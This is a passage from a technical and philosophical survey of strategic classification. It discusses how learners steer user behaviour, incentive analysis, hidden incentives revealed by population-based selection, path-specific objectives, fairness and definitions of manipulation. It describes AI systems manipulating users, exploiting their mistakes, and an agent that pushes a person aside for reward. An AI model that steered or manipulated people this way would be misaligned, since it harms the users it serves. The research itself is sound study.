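All of this takes users' costs as given, but some learners can change them. Levanon and Rosenfeld give the example of a bank that issues credit cards and also uses the number of cards an applicant holds as a feature. By changing its fees or eligibility rules, the bank changes how hard it is for applicants to alter that number. To include this in training, Levanon and Rosenfeld minimise the loss over the classifier and the cost function together, with a penalty r(c₀, c) for changing the original cost c₀ to a new cost c.

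An experiment tested the idea on two synthetic clusters of users. Only the first feature separates qualified from unqualified users, and the second is noise. As with the linear cost in the spam experiment, only movement in a direction v costs much, so the classifier's weights have to point along v. The initial v weights both features equally, so the classifier has to do the same. Its accuracy was 72%.

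The learner could then choose v as well, within 2 of its original value on each coordinate. It made the first feature much more costly to change than the second, moving v from (0.5, 0.5) to (2.3, 0.6). This allowed it to rely mainly on the first feature, and its accuracy rose to 97%. A learner given the best possible v reached 100%.

The 25-point gain comes from simulated users, and a real bank would have less freedom to redesign its applicants' options. But the experiment shows that the gradient that trains a classifier to account for how hard it is for people to change their features can also adjust that difficulty to suit the classifier. A learner that does this shapes behaviour in a stronger sense than one that moves a threshold, because it changes what people are able to do as well as what they get for doing it.

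### Is steering just accuracy?

There is a good case against separating foresight from shaping at all. A bank wants its classifier to be accurate once it is in use. The full gradient is the gradient of the loss after deployment, and a bank that drops the indirect part fits its rule to behaviour that applicants won't show once the rule applies. Every threshold in the relevant range changes how some applicants behave, so the bank can't leave behaviour alone. On this view, choosing 0.7 is no more an attempt to shape applicants than choosing 0.5. The same threshold can also count as steering or not depending on what it replaces, which makes the distinction look like a matter of convention.

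In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) offer a way to test whether a system has a reason to influence some variable. They draw a diagram with arrows from the system's decision to everything it affects, and on to the utility that training maximises. They then keep the best decision in place but give the variable the value it would have had under a different decision. If the expected utility changes, there is an instrumental control incentive on that variable, meaning that controlling it is a means to higher utility. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility.

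For the bank, this means keeping the threshold at 0.7 but letting applicants present the scores they would present under 0.5. The error rate rises from zero to 20%, so the bank has an instrumental control incentive on its applicants' scores. This is the same comparison as in the bracket of the decomposition, R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ). If the bank trains on a fixed set of original scores, its training objective has no arrow from the threshold to the scores, so the incentive is absent, though applicants will still react once the bank deploys the threshold.

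The objection is therefore right about a learner that minimises loss after deployment, which can't foresee its effect on people without also selecting for that effect. It doesn't apply to every learner, because a learner can minimise something else. A bank that holds scores fixed, for example, ends up with a different threshold. The choice of reference changes the size of the steering part, but it doesn't make the distinction arbitrary, because that part is zero for every reference if people don't respond at all.

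Everitt and colleagues point out that the analysis requires knowing what causes what, and that it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. It also misses side effects, since a system can change people a great deal without having any incentive to do so. And it doesn't distinguish a bank that exploits its applicants from one that only wants to undo their gaming. At 0.7, the bank accepts exactly the people it would have accepted at 0.5 if nobody had reacted. We can't tell from the diagram whether that makes the steering acceptable, because that is a moral question.

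### Steering by selection

A learning algorithm may still steer people's behaviour when its loss leaves out their responses. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish between incentives that are present and incentives that a learning algorithm acts on. An incentive to change the data is present if changing the data would improve performance. It is revealed if the algorithm would learn to change the data given unlimited capacity and experience, and hidden if it wouldn't.

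They built small tests to find out which algorithms act on such incentives. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance in the next round and can be predicted perfectly. The learner can thus make its later task easier by accepting an extra squared error of about 0.25 now. Ordinary gradient descent passed this test because it did not make that trade.

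Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss function stayed the same, but large populations now often failed the test. Gradient descent uses only the error in the current round, whereas selection favours learners that happen to have made their own later rounds easier.

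In another test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point in the current round but loses it a full point in the next. An agent trained only on its current reward should always defect, but adding the selection step often made it cooperate. Even without that step, an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its previous and current moves were usually the same, so its rewards tended to be higher when it cooperated than when it defected. It therefore attributed an effect of its previous move to its current one.

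A bank could introduce the same kind of selection without noticing if each branch trained its classifier on fixed data and head office each year copied the classifier from the branch with the fewest errors. No branch's loss function would contain the applicants' response, but the response would affect the error counts, so head office would still select for it. Judging whether a learner steers people therefore requires examining how it chooses among finished classifiers as well as how it trains each one.

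Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that a learner doesn't benefit from changes it made earlier. With rotation, the results of both tests were close to those without selection, except in some settings with few learners and very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where showing people a topic makes them more interested in it. The tests are deliberately simple, so they show that selection can reveal an incentive but not how often this happens in deployed systems.

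### Cutting the path through people

A more direct remedy is to stop people's responses to a decision from affecting its score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for "delicate state", meaning parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to specify a good reward for. People's preferences are their main example. They score each action as if the delicate state had developed as it would have under a default action. The system can still react to changes in people, but causing those changes doesn't raise its score.

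In strategic classification, this means minimising R(φ, θ) alone, with the responses to a default classifier φ held fixed. A common shortcut is to block the gradient through users' responses. The learner recomputes these responses to the latest classifier at every step, but treats them as constants and follows only the direct gradient. The table shows where different choices lead in the loan example if the bank starts with a threshold of 0.5, minimises errors, and raises the threshold in small steps when it retrains.

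| What the bank holds fixed | Threshold | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.5 | 20% |
| Responses to a default threshold of 0.5 | Just above 0.5 | Almost 20% |
| Responses to its latest threshold, updated each round | 0.6 | 10% |
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0% |

Leaving out the indirect gradient, which passes through people's responses, lowers the bank's accuracy by 10 to 20 points. When Geary and colleagues left it out while training neural networks, accuracy mostly fell by less than five points and sometimes rose. A learner loses little accuracy by ignoring people's responses if its search exploits them poorly.

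Using a path-specific objective can also greatly reduce an agent's reward. In a toy example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way and earns 1. The method is meant to give up the extra 9, because the agent could get it only by using the person as a means.

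Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on the simulated news recommender, where rotating learners had failed. They applied it to the step that selects among recommenders, using three defaults for how users' preferences would have developed. All three slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time. Accuracy may have dropped so little because gradient descent already left out the effect on users, so only the selection step had to change.

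But preferences still drifted, even when recommendations were completely random, because simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. They drifted faster under accurate recommenders, which show people the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if people are stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They say stability is hard to prove, though a single bad outcome can disprove it. Krueger and colleagues add that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them.

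A learner's fixed reference can also reflect the learner's own earlier influence. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user, so that the recommender is no longer rewarded for changing the user's opinions. They warn that this model must predict what the original user would click, excluding the effect of posts the user has already read. A bank that retrains on last year's applications has the same problem, because those applicants were already responding to last year's rule.

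The bank that blocks the gradient and retrains its threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 still influences its applicants. It treats their scores as given at every step, but by the time it stops, a fifth of all applicants are raising their scores by 0.1 on average. The same share would raise their scores by the same average amount under the threshold of 0.7 that a steering bank would have chosen.

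## What users are pushed towards: gaming, improvement and cost

We can't tell from how many people a classifier moves, or how far, whether they end up better off or become better at repaying loans. That depends on what the learner minimises. In the loan example, the bank minimises only errors and sets its threshold at 0.7, which only applicants who will repay find worth crossing. Their effort shows the bank that they started above 0.5 but doesn't make them better borrowers.

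### What qualified users pay

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* measures the price of this with the social burden:

burden(θ) = E[ min c(x, x') | y = 1 ]

The minimum is over every x' that the classifier accepts, so the burden is the lowest cost of being accepted, averaged over qualified users. The average includes users for whom crossing the decision boundary isn't worthwhile, so the burden doesn't depend on how people actually respond.

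In the loan example, a threshold t of at least 0.5 has a burden on users of 5(t − 0.5)², measured in loans. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the error rate from 20% to 10% and adds 0.05 to the burden. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 cuts the error rate from 10% to zero but adds 0.15, three times as much for the same reduction in errors.

The paper argues that a learner should consider every threshold between the one that is best when people don't react and the one that is best under exact best response, which has the highest burden. An aid organisation, for example, may not want to make it hard for disaster victims to prove their need, even if some undeserving claims get through. The paper also notes that stable points below the optimum have a lower burden. In the loan example, a bank that retrains in small steps stops at 0.6, where the burden is a quarter of what it is at 0.7.

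### Unequal costs

So far every applicant has faced the same manipulation cost. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies an advantaged group and a disadvantaged group whose manipulation cost is higher. For instance, some students can pay for test preparation and retake an exam, while others can't. The learner must use the same classifier for both groups. Hu and colleagues prove that any classifier worth choosing wrongly accepts only members of the advantaged group and wrongly rejects only members of the disadvantaged one.

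Suppose half of the bank's applicants, group A, can raise their scores by up to 0.2, while the other half, group B, face twice the cost and can raise theirs by only 0.1. The right threshold is 0.7 for group A and 0.6 for group B. At 0.65, the bank lends to 5% of group A, who will default, and rejects 5% of group B, who would have repaid. Any other threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 reduces one kind of error but increases the other by the same amount, so the overall error rate stays at 5%.

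Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing group B can leave both groups worse off. Suppose group B is slightly larger, so the bank prefers a threshold of 0.6. If a subsidy then halves group B's cost, the bank can raise the threshold to 0.7 and make no errors. Qualified members of group B now spend 0.2 on average instead of 0.1, despite the subsidy. Group A faces the stricter threshold too, and no applicant in either group gains.

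Groups can also bear different burdens even when their costs are the same. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* examines 301,536 real credit scores and finds that black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Assuming that raising a score by one point costs everyone the same, the difference in burden grows as the lender raises its threshold.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) considers people who can change their true label, for example by deciding whether to comply with a rule. Equal error rates across groups normally conflict with predictive parity, which requires that a positive decision be equally reliable for each group. The conflict disappears if both groups have the same share of positive labels. Penn and Patty show that a learner can equalize the shares by adjusting what a decision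 is worth to each group, but the same decision may then have different consequences for people in different groups.

### Adding users' interests to the objective

Levanon and Rosenfeld propose a more direct remedy. They add λR to the learner's loss, where R measures harm to users and λ sets how much it counts. They give three versions:

R_utility = − Σ [ h(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)) ]

R_burden = Σ min c(x, x'), summed over qualified users, with x' accepted

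R_recourse = Σ sig(−f(x)) · sig(−f(Δ(x)))

The utility penalty falls as users' benefit from the decision, minus their costs, rises. The burden penalty is the social burden written as a sum. A rejected user has recourse if a worthwhile change would get them accepted. In the third formula, f is the score and sig is the logistic function, so the product is close to 1 only for users whom the classifier clearly rejects both before and after they respond. All three penalties are differentiable once the learner smooths the responses.

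They tested the penalties on credit card data, using a balanced sample of 3,000 customers with 11 features, and varied the penalty strength λ. For all three measures, a mild penalty benefited users greatly and reduced accuracy little or not at all. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy more. They simulated the customers' responses, as in their other experiments.

We should expect some of this benefit from any smooth trade-off. Small changes to the weights of the most accurate classifier barely affect its accuracy, but they can noticeably reduce the burden. With several features, there may also be many classifiers that are about equally accurate but place different burdens on users. The loan example has neither advantage, because it has only one feature and its error rate rises steadily as the threshold moves away from 0.7. If the bank adds λ times the social burden to its error rate, the threshold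 doesn't move until λ exceeds 0.5. At λ = 1 it drops to 0.6, where the error rate is 10%.

The recourse formula also has a loophole, because rescaling the weights changes the penalty without changing any decision. For example, a user with a score of −3 who doesn't move contributes 0.91 to the penalty, but this falls towards 0.25 as the weights shrink. A learner should therefore check the actual decisions as well as the penalty.

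With fixed labels, more recourse isn't obviously a good thing. Lowering the bank's threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 gives recourse to another fifth of applicants, all of whom will default. The utility penalty also favours this change, and half of the benefit included in it goes to those applicants. A loan they can't repay may harm them in the long run, which is one reason the social burden includes only qualified users. Recourse is more valuable when the change that gets someone accepted also makes them more likely to repay.

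### Rewarding improvement

Gaming changes the features but not the true label, while improvement changes both. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines the improvement a classifier causes as the average label after people respond minus the average label before. The classifier encourages improvement if this difference is positive.

Their example is a company that uses open-source contributions to select software engineers. Contributing may make people more skilled, or skilled people may contribute more. Both explanations can fit the same records, but rewarding contributions produces better engineers only if the first is true.

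Miller, Milli and Hardt prove that this problem is unavoidable. Suppose a learner had a method that found a classifier encouraging improvement whenever one existed. For any two directly related variables, the learner could treat one as the label and let people change only the other. The method would find a suitable classifier if the second variable causes the first, and would find none if the causation runs the other way. Repeating this for every pair would reveal the direction of every causal link, which observational data generally can't do. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average. Experiments can still supply the missing causal knowledge.

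A classifier can lead users to improve without using only causal features, because what users do depends on their costs as well as on the rule. In another of the paper's examples, skill depends on x, and the classifier rewards only z, which is a result of skill. If x and z are equally hard to change and don't affect each other's cost, users raise z by 1 and leave x alone. With one cost function that makes raising both together easier than raising z alone, users raise z by 1.25 and x by 0.75, and their average skill also rises by 0.75.

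Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, identify another obstacle, which is that the available measurements may respond more to gaming than to improvement. Suppose a school wants students to study but sees only their test scores. If an hour spent memorising old papers raises the score more than an hour of study, no rule based on the score will make studying the better choice. The school needs a measurement that responds more to study. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this work to pass-or-fail decisions and to users who don't fully know the rule or what causes what.

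*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) shows that repeated tests offer a way around the problem. In its model, users move up or down a series of levels, and part of any real improvement lasts until the next test, while the effect of gaming disappears. Suppose each test requires one extra point, which costs 1 to earn honestly and 0.6 to fake, and users retain 80% of what they learn. Honest improvement then costs 1 for the first test and 0.2 for each later one. Over three tests, that comes to 1.4, compared with 1.8 for faking every point.

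In Huang and colleagues' version, the tests also get harder and the rewards larger. They find that small steps between levels can make honesty the better long-term policy, even though gaming costs less on each test. A user who looks only at the next test will still game it. Under other sequences of tests, completely unqualified users can reach very high levels.

### A cause and a correlate

A bank that judges applicants on two features can influence which one they work on. Suppose it sees each applicant's savings and number of credit lines, scaled so that the two start out independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. An applicant repays if their savings and the steadiness of their income, which the bank can't see, add up to at least zero. Before applicants react to the classifier, the number of credit lines equals the steadiness of income, but opening more lines doesn't make income steadier.

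A loan is worth 1, and each unit increase costs 1 for savings and 0.8 for the number of credit lines. With a linear rule and linear costs like these, applicants change only the feature that adds most to their score per unit of cost. Savings have a weight of 1 throughout the table.

| What the bank does | Weight on credit lines | Threshold | What applicants raise | Error rate | Share who will repay |
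|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 1 | 0 | Credit lines | 43% | 50% |
| Minimises errors, assuming fixed labels | 1 | 1.25 | Credit lines | 0% | 50% |
| Uses savings only | 0 | 1 | Savings | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Rewards improvement, with a safety margin | 0.5 | 0.5 | Savings | 0% | 75% |
| Rewards improvement as much as possible | Just under 0.8 | 0.2 | Savings | 0% | 84% |

The bank that assumes fixed labels predicts perfectly, but its applicants open credit lines that benefit no one. The bank in the fourth row predicts just as well, and 50% more people will repay. Under both rules, applicants spend about a quarter of a loan's value on average. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the rule in the fourth row, even if the bank measures accuracy on the labels people have after responding.

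A bank does better to keep credit lines in its classifier but give them too little weight to be worth changing. Credit lines still carry information about income, and a bank that ignores them rejects some people with steady incomes who would have repaid.

In the last row, the weight on credit lines goes just above 0.8 while the threshold stays at 0.2, and everyone switches from saving to opening credit lines. The error rate jumps from zero to 34%, and the share who will repay falls back to 50%. The same happens if credit lines are slightly easier to open than the bank thought. A gradient that follows each applicant's current response doesn't show that this switch is near. A weight of 0.5 is safer because it works as long as credit lines cost more than 0.5 per unit.

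Penalising a correlate of a behaviour can also lead some people to do more of it and others less. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models writers who decide how much of a text to leave to a language model and how much to edit the result. A detector flags texts with too much of one attribute, such as words typical of AI writing. Some writers respond by using the language model more. They previously held back because such words made their texts worse, but now they have to edit the words out anyway. With a little more editing, they can benefit from whatever the model does better than they do. Other writers use the model less to avoid being flagged, and their texts get worse.

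The model shows that such writers can exist but doesn't estimate how common they are. It also predicts that the detected attribute rises when language models arrive and falls once people start looking for it. The researchers found this pattern in the use of certain words in scientific abstracts. A fall in the use of those words is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped using AI to write, just as more credit lines would be weak evidence of steadier incomes.

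### A model of the label inside the gradient

A learner who wants to account for improvement during training needs to predict the label that users will have after responding. If m(Δ) is that prediction, the gradient gains a third part, in addition to the direct and indirect gradients:

(∂ℓ/∂m)(∂m/∂Δ)(∂Δ/∂θ)

This part traces how the classifier changes users' features, how those features change the label, and how the label changes the loss. Users change their features to be accepted, so the loss falls when acceptance is the correct decision for their new features.

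An early method of this kind rewards improvement explicitly. Rosenfeld, Ravindranath and colleagues (2020), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, consider models that people use as guides to action, such as a winemaker who adjusts next year's wine to raise its predicted quality. Each user takes a step in the direction that raises the prediction fastest, changing only the features that can change. The learner minimises

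Σ (f(x) − y)² + λ Σ max{0, y − low(x')}

where f(x) is the prediction and low(x') is a cautious estimate of the outcome after the user's step. The left-hand term measures accuracy on the original data. The right-hand term, which they call lookahead regularisation, penalises the model unless the outcome is likely to be at least as good as before.

The cautious estimate comes from a separate model, because f could otherwise reduce the penalty by predicting excellent outcomes where there is no data. The learner trains this second model with extra weight on cases that resemble where users will move. Training alternates between the two models, and the gradient for f passes through both the users' steps and the cautious estimate.

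Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this on wine data with 13 features. When only some features could change, following an ordinary model improved about 40% of the wines. Lookahead regularisation raised this share to 100% with little or no loss of accuracy. The learner changed the weights on the adjustable features, sometimes reversing their signs, and compensated with small changes to the other weights. On diabetes data, the method also improved outcomes without losing accuracy by giving more weight to a noisy blood measurement that the ordinary model had barely used.

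A formula fitted to the full dataset generated these outcomes, and nobody tested the changes on real wine or patients. The method also assumes that the relation between features and outcomes stays the same when people change their features. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the example of a heart-risk model that links alcohol with lower risk, which might lead a doctor to recommend a daily glass of wine. Lookahead regularisation could prevent advice that takes patients outside the range of the data, but it couldn't detect a hidden factor that explains the link, because it assumes there is none.

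Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, drop that assumption, but the learner must say which features are causes. Their label model takes the causal features after the response and the correlates from before it, since changing a correlate doesn't change whatever it originally indicated. The training label is

y + μ · ( m(new causes, old correlates) − y )

where μ is close to 1 for users who move and close to 0 for those who don't. The learner combines this with the strategic hinge loss. It then retrains over ten rounds, using a model of the original data to reconstruct the correlates that users have altered. An optional exploration term pushes users towards regions where the learner has little data, so that it can see what happens to their labels there.

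The classifiers are trained only for accuracy, but users can improve as a by-product. In one artificial example, a classifier that accounted for gaming but assumed fixed labels was 80% accurate. One that also accounted for changes in labels reached 89% by letting some unqualified users change their features in ways that made them qualified. In another example, changing the causal feature made qualified users unqualified, and the best rule used only the correlated feature.

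The table gives their results on card fraud data, with simulated responses and labels. Net improvement is the rise in the share of users with a positive label. Welfare is the average value to users of the decision, coded as −1 or +1, minus what they spend.

| Training method | Accuracy | Net improvement | Users who move | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 66.7% | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.25 |
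| Models responses, fixed labels | 78.4% | 0.8% | 45.9% | −0.16 |
| Models responses and labels | 86.6% | 10.2% | 58.9% | −0.48 |
| Same, with exploration | 87.8% | 12.2% | 60.1% | −0.65 |

Accuracy and improvement both rise, while welfare falls. A learner that rejected everyone would leave users with a welfare of −1, so at −0.65 their costs cancel most of the benefit of being accepted. This measure leaves out any benefit of the improvement itself, such as being better able to manage money. Still, it shows that a learner can make people better qualified and leave them worse off on balance. If their costs matter, the learner has to include them in the objective, as with Levanon and Rosenfeld's penalties.

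On spam data, Horowitz and Rosenfeld made one feature helpful up to a point and harmful beyond it. The learner that assumed fixed labels pushed users past that point, changing the labels of 7.2% of all users from positive to negative. It was 84% accurate, below its estimated 91%. Modelling how labels change raised accuracy to about 92%. Accuracy fell only gradually as more features were misclassified as causal or non-causal. Even with every feature misclassified, the method beat the fixed-label learner on this dataset, so part of its advantage must come from something else, perhaps the extra rounds of data.

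*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* estimates the probability of a positive label at each set of features and assumes that users who move take on the probability at their new position, so it doesn't need to sort features into causes and correlates. Positive labels stay positive. If a user's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.7, a negative label becomes positive with probability 0.5, which makes the overall probability 0.7. To compare classifiers fairly, the method draws one random number per user and uses it to set that user's label under every classifier. The paper proves that if the learner knows the true probabilities, the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of features. A practical version uses estimates instead, and its guarantee depends on how accurate they are.

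The paper shows that, when there is only one feature, the best threshold lies between the one that ignores responses and the one that assumes fixed labels. Suppose that in the loan example an applicant's probability of repaying equals their score, even after they raise it. The best threshold is then 0.7, the same as with fixed labels, because applicants who stop at 0.7 are more likely to repay than those who stop at 0.5. If instead everyone who reaches 0.5 will repay, any threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 gives perfect accuracy. But 70% of applicants will repay with a threshold of 0.5, compared with 50% at 0.7, so the lower threshold is better if improvement matters.

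All of this depends on the features being causes of the outcome. In the two-feature example, the method would treat an applicant who opens more credit lines as a better borrower. For the rule in the first row of that table, with equal weights and a threshold of zero, it would predict no errors, but the actual error rate is 43%. Nothing in the applicants' original records would reveal the mistake.

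## Incentive design or manipulation

A rule's effect on people's finances doesn't determine whether it treats them fairly. For example, a rule could make people better borrowers by misleading them. The usual objection to a learner that steers people is that it manipulates them. In strategic classification, "manipulation" normally refers to users changing their features, which carries a "manipulation cost", but here it refers to what a learner may do to users. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, warn that systems built to account for strategic users "may end up manipulating the population", citing earlier work showing that such systems can increase inequality. Increased inequality is a harm, but whether it is also manipulation depends on what counts as manipulation.

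### Accounts of manipulation

In the influential paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. It can cost people money, but they think the deeper harm is to autonomy. An influence is covert in their sense if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Someone who knows about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration, or resist it.

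In the loan example, an applicant with a score of 0.6 who reads that the threshold is 0.7 knows what the bank requires and what it offers in return. The applicant probably doesn't know that the bank would have chosen 0.5 if nobody reacted. Whether this counts as hidden influence depends on what must be disclosed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective that is hidden from them. Under this definition, hiding the reason for a rule could matter even if the rule is public. But most applicants can correctly guess that the bank wants its money back.

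Not all manipulation is hidden, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, points out that people usually notice nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, and know what the other person wants. Most of us would still call these manipulation.

Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. In 2025 he extended this to cover pressure. On the newer account, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and people who give in to nagging make the mistake of acting against their better judgement.

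Some philosophers say that for something to count as manipulation, the manipulator must regard the belief or reason they instill as a bad one, while others say it must actually be bad. The difference matters for trained systems because a gradient step involves no opinion about good reasons. On the first view, only the people behind the system can manipulate anyone.

The standard model of strategic classification rules out manipulation that exploits users' mistakes, because its users don't make any. An applicant who spends half of a loan's value to move from 0.6 to 0.7 is still better off. Training can exploit mistakes only if the response model includes some, such as misread weights or loss aversion. Making response models more realistic therefore makes this kind of manipulation possible.

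Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that goes beyond rational persuasion but falls short of coercion. This definition alone would cover every threshold, since the bank penalizes applicants who miss it, but it would also cover every price. Joel Rudinow counts pressure as manipulative only if it plays on a supposed weakness that will keep the target from resisting. His condition again excludes users who simply compare gains with costs.

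Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition for AI systems, but describe four elements that definitions draw on:

- Incentive: influencing people would improve the system's reward or loss during training.
- Intent: we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective.
- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
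- Harm: people are worse off on balance than if the system had not acted.

They think manipulation probably requires covertness. In their view, someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. An incentive to manipulate isn't enough to make a system manipulative, because the system may not act on it.

Whether an applicant is harmed depends on what we compare the outcome with. An applicant who starts at 0.55 spends 0.75 of a loan's value to reach 0.7. That leaves the applicant 0.25 better off than if the bank lent to nobody, but 0.75 worse off than under a threshold of 0.5. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that arranges maths exercises to help students learn more would then count as manipulative.

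### Open incentives can be wrong too

Most of these accounts look for something wrong in how a person comes to decide, but the political theorist Ruth Grant argues that an incentive can be wrong even if it is open and people accept it freely. *Ethics and Incentives* (Grant, 2006) contrasts two views of incentives. If an incentive is a trade, the only question is whether both sides agreed to it. If it is a form of power, a way to get people to do what someone else wants, we should also ask whether its purpose is legitimate and how it affects the character of those involved.

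Her clearest example, in the CFA Institute's *Untangling the Ethics of Incentives* (2012), is plea bargaining. The prosecutor and the defendant both agree to the deal and gain from it. But either an innocent person pleads guilty or a guilty one gets less punishment than they deserve, so the deal doesn't serve the purposes of criminal justice.

Offering people a choice does not settle whether an incentive is manipulative. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, Grant remarks that a mouse in a maze can also choose between left and right. She objects that incentives treat people as reactive and malleable, and cites evidence that people can find this insulting. For example, paying for blood can reduce the number of people willing to give it. The same objection could be made to the best-response formula, which describes users only by what they gain and what they give up.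 A university that rewards volunteering in admissions might get more volunteers but teach them to judge each hour by how much it helps their application.

Grant reserves the term "incentives strictly speaking" for benefits that someone deliberately offers to change behaviour, as opposed to the automatic workings of a market. She admits that the line is hard to draw. A bank that sets its threshold at 0.5 from old records gives people a reason to raise their scores without designing that reason. If it instead picks 0.7 because of how applicants will react, it has designed the reason and should be able to justify its purpose. This doesn't exactly fit Grant's definition, because the loan is not a bonus for raising a score. The bank would be offering loans anyway and designs only the condition for getting one.

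### The defence

The case for calling strategic training incentive design, and not manipulation, rests on four premises:

1. The learner publishes the rule.
2. The rule changes users' options, not their beliefs.
3. Users know the rule and choose for themselves.
4. Exam boards and tax codes do the same, and we accept them.

Real learners often publish only part of a rule. Carroll and colleagues note that almost all popular recommendation platforms keep their systems secret for fear of gaming, and that Twitter withheld its models' weights even when it released other parts of its algorithm. Tools that explain a decision may give users only the importance of each feature. Complete secrecy is easier to defend, because people can't respond to a rule they don't know, which weakens the learner's influence. Partial disclosure is more worrying, because people may learn enough to act without learning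 enough to judge whether acting is worthwhile.

Some philosophers support the claim about options and beliefs. Claudia Mills, for instance, reserves the word "manipulation" for certain changes in how someone sees a choice, not changes in the choice itself. Ordinary usage is broader. Rudinow describes a man who pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist realizes he is pretending, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him. He seems to have manipulated her too, although she believes nothing false. The political scientist William Riker described such tactics as "structuring the world so you can win".

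Arranging people's options isn't enough to count as manipulation, or every price and every law would qualify. A defender of incentive design can fairly ask for something more, such as a false impression. A bank that publishes a rule rewarding extra credit lines can give the false impression that they make someone a safer borrower, and some applicants may open them because they believe it.

Defenders can also point out that the bank has to set some threshold, and that any threshold in the relevant range will lead someone to change their behavior. People defend nudges, which are subtle changes in how choices are presented, in a similar way. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so it may as well be the healthy food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded subway car who can't help bumping into other passengers, but still isn't entitled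 to push a rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, the bank is still responsible for which influence it chooses.

Knowing the rule is of limited use to people who can't realistically refuse to follow it. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of coercion as limiting someone's acceptable choices to a single option. An applicant who needs a loan may be in that position if every lender relies on the same score, or if only one lender is available. A defender can answer that the problem is monopoly, since a human loan officer would have the same power over applicants, and that the remedy is more lenders rather than a change in how the classifier is trained. This seems right, but it also means that publishing a rule doesn't make the choice free.

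Applicants also know less than the bank, which has a model of how they would respond to thresholds it never announced. A defender can call this an ordinary advantage, like the one shops get from market research. A more useful question is whether the learner's gain depends on people not understanding what is happening. Alan Strudler, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, describes manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it.

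A learner with a response model can check whether it benefits from users misunderstanding its rule by comparing the best result it can get from them as they are with the best it could get if they understood the rule perfectly. For example, the bank whose applicants misperceived its threshold would make fewer errors if they saw it clearly, so it has a reason to explain the rule.

The comparison with exam boards and tax codes shows only that open incentives can be acceptable. A tax on cigarettes is meant to improve people's health, and legislators have to defend it in public, whereas a learner may only want people to be predictable. Hardt and colleagues describe how a video platform could reward creators for consistency because this makes their popularity easier to predict. Defenders can reply that firms don't normally have to show that their terms are good for customers, and that borrowers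 as a group may benefit from accurate lending. But on Grant's view, even taxes and exams need a legitimate purpose, so a learner would still need one.

### Four cases

The table applies these accounts to four learners.

| Learner | Hidden influence | Induced mistake | Carroll and colleagues' elements | Grant's standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with one public threshold | No | No | Incentive and intent; harm depends on the comparison | Acceptable if people can refuse |
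| Rule that makes people buy a useless credential | Only if people think it is useful | Only if people think it is useful | Incentive and intent; harm through waste | Doubtful purpose |
| Learner that profits from misread weights | Yes, though the weights are public | Yes | All four | Fails |
| Personal thresholds that take each user's full willingness to pay | Only if people don't know about them | No | Incentive, intent and harm; covertness varies | Fails on purpose |

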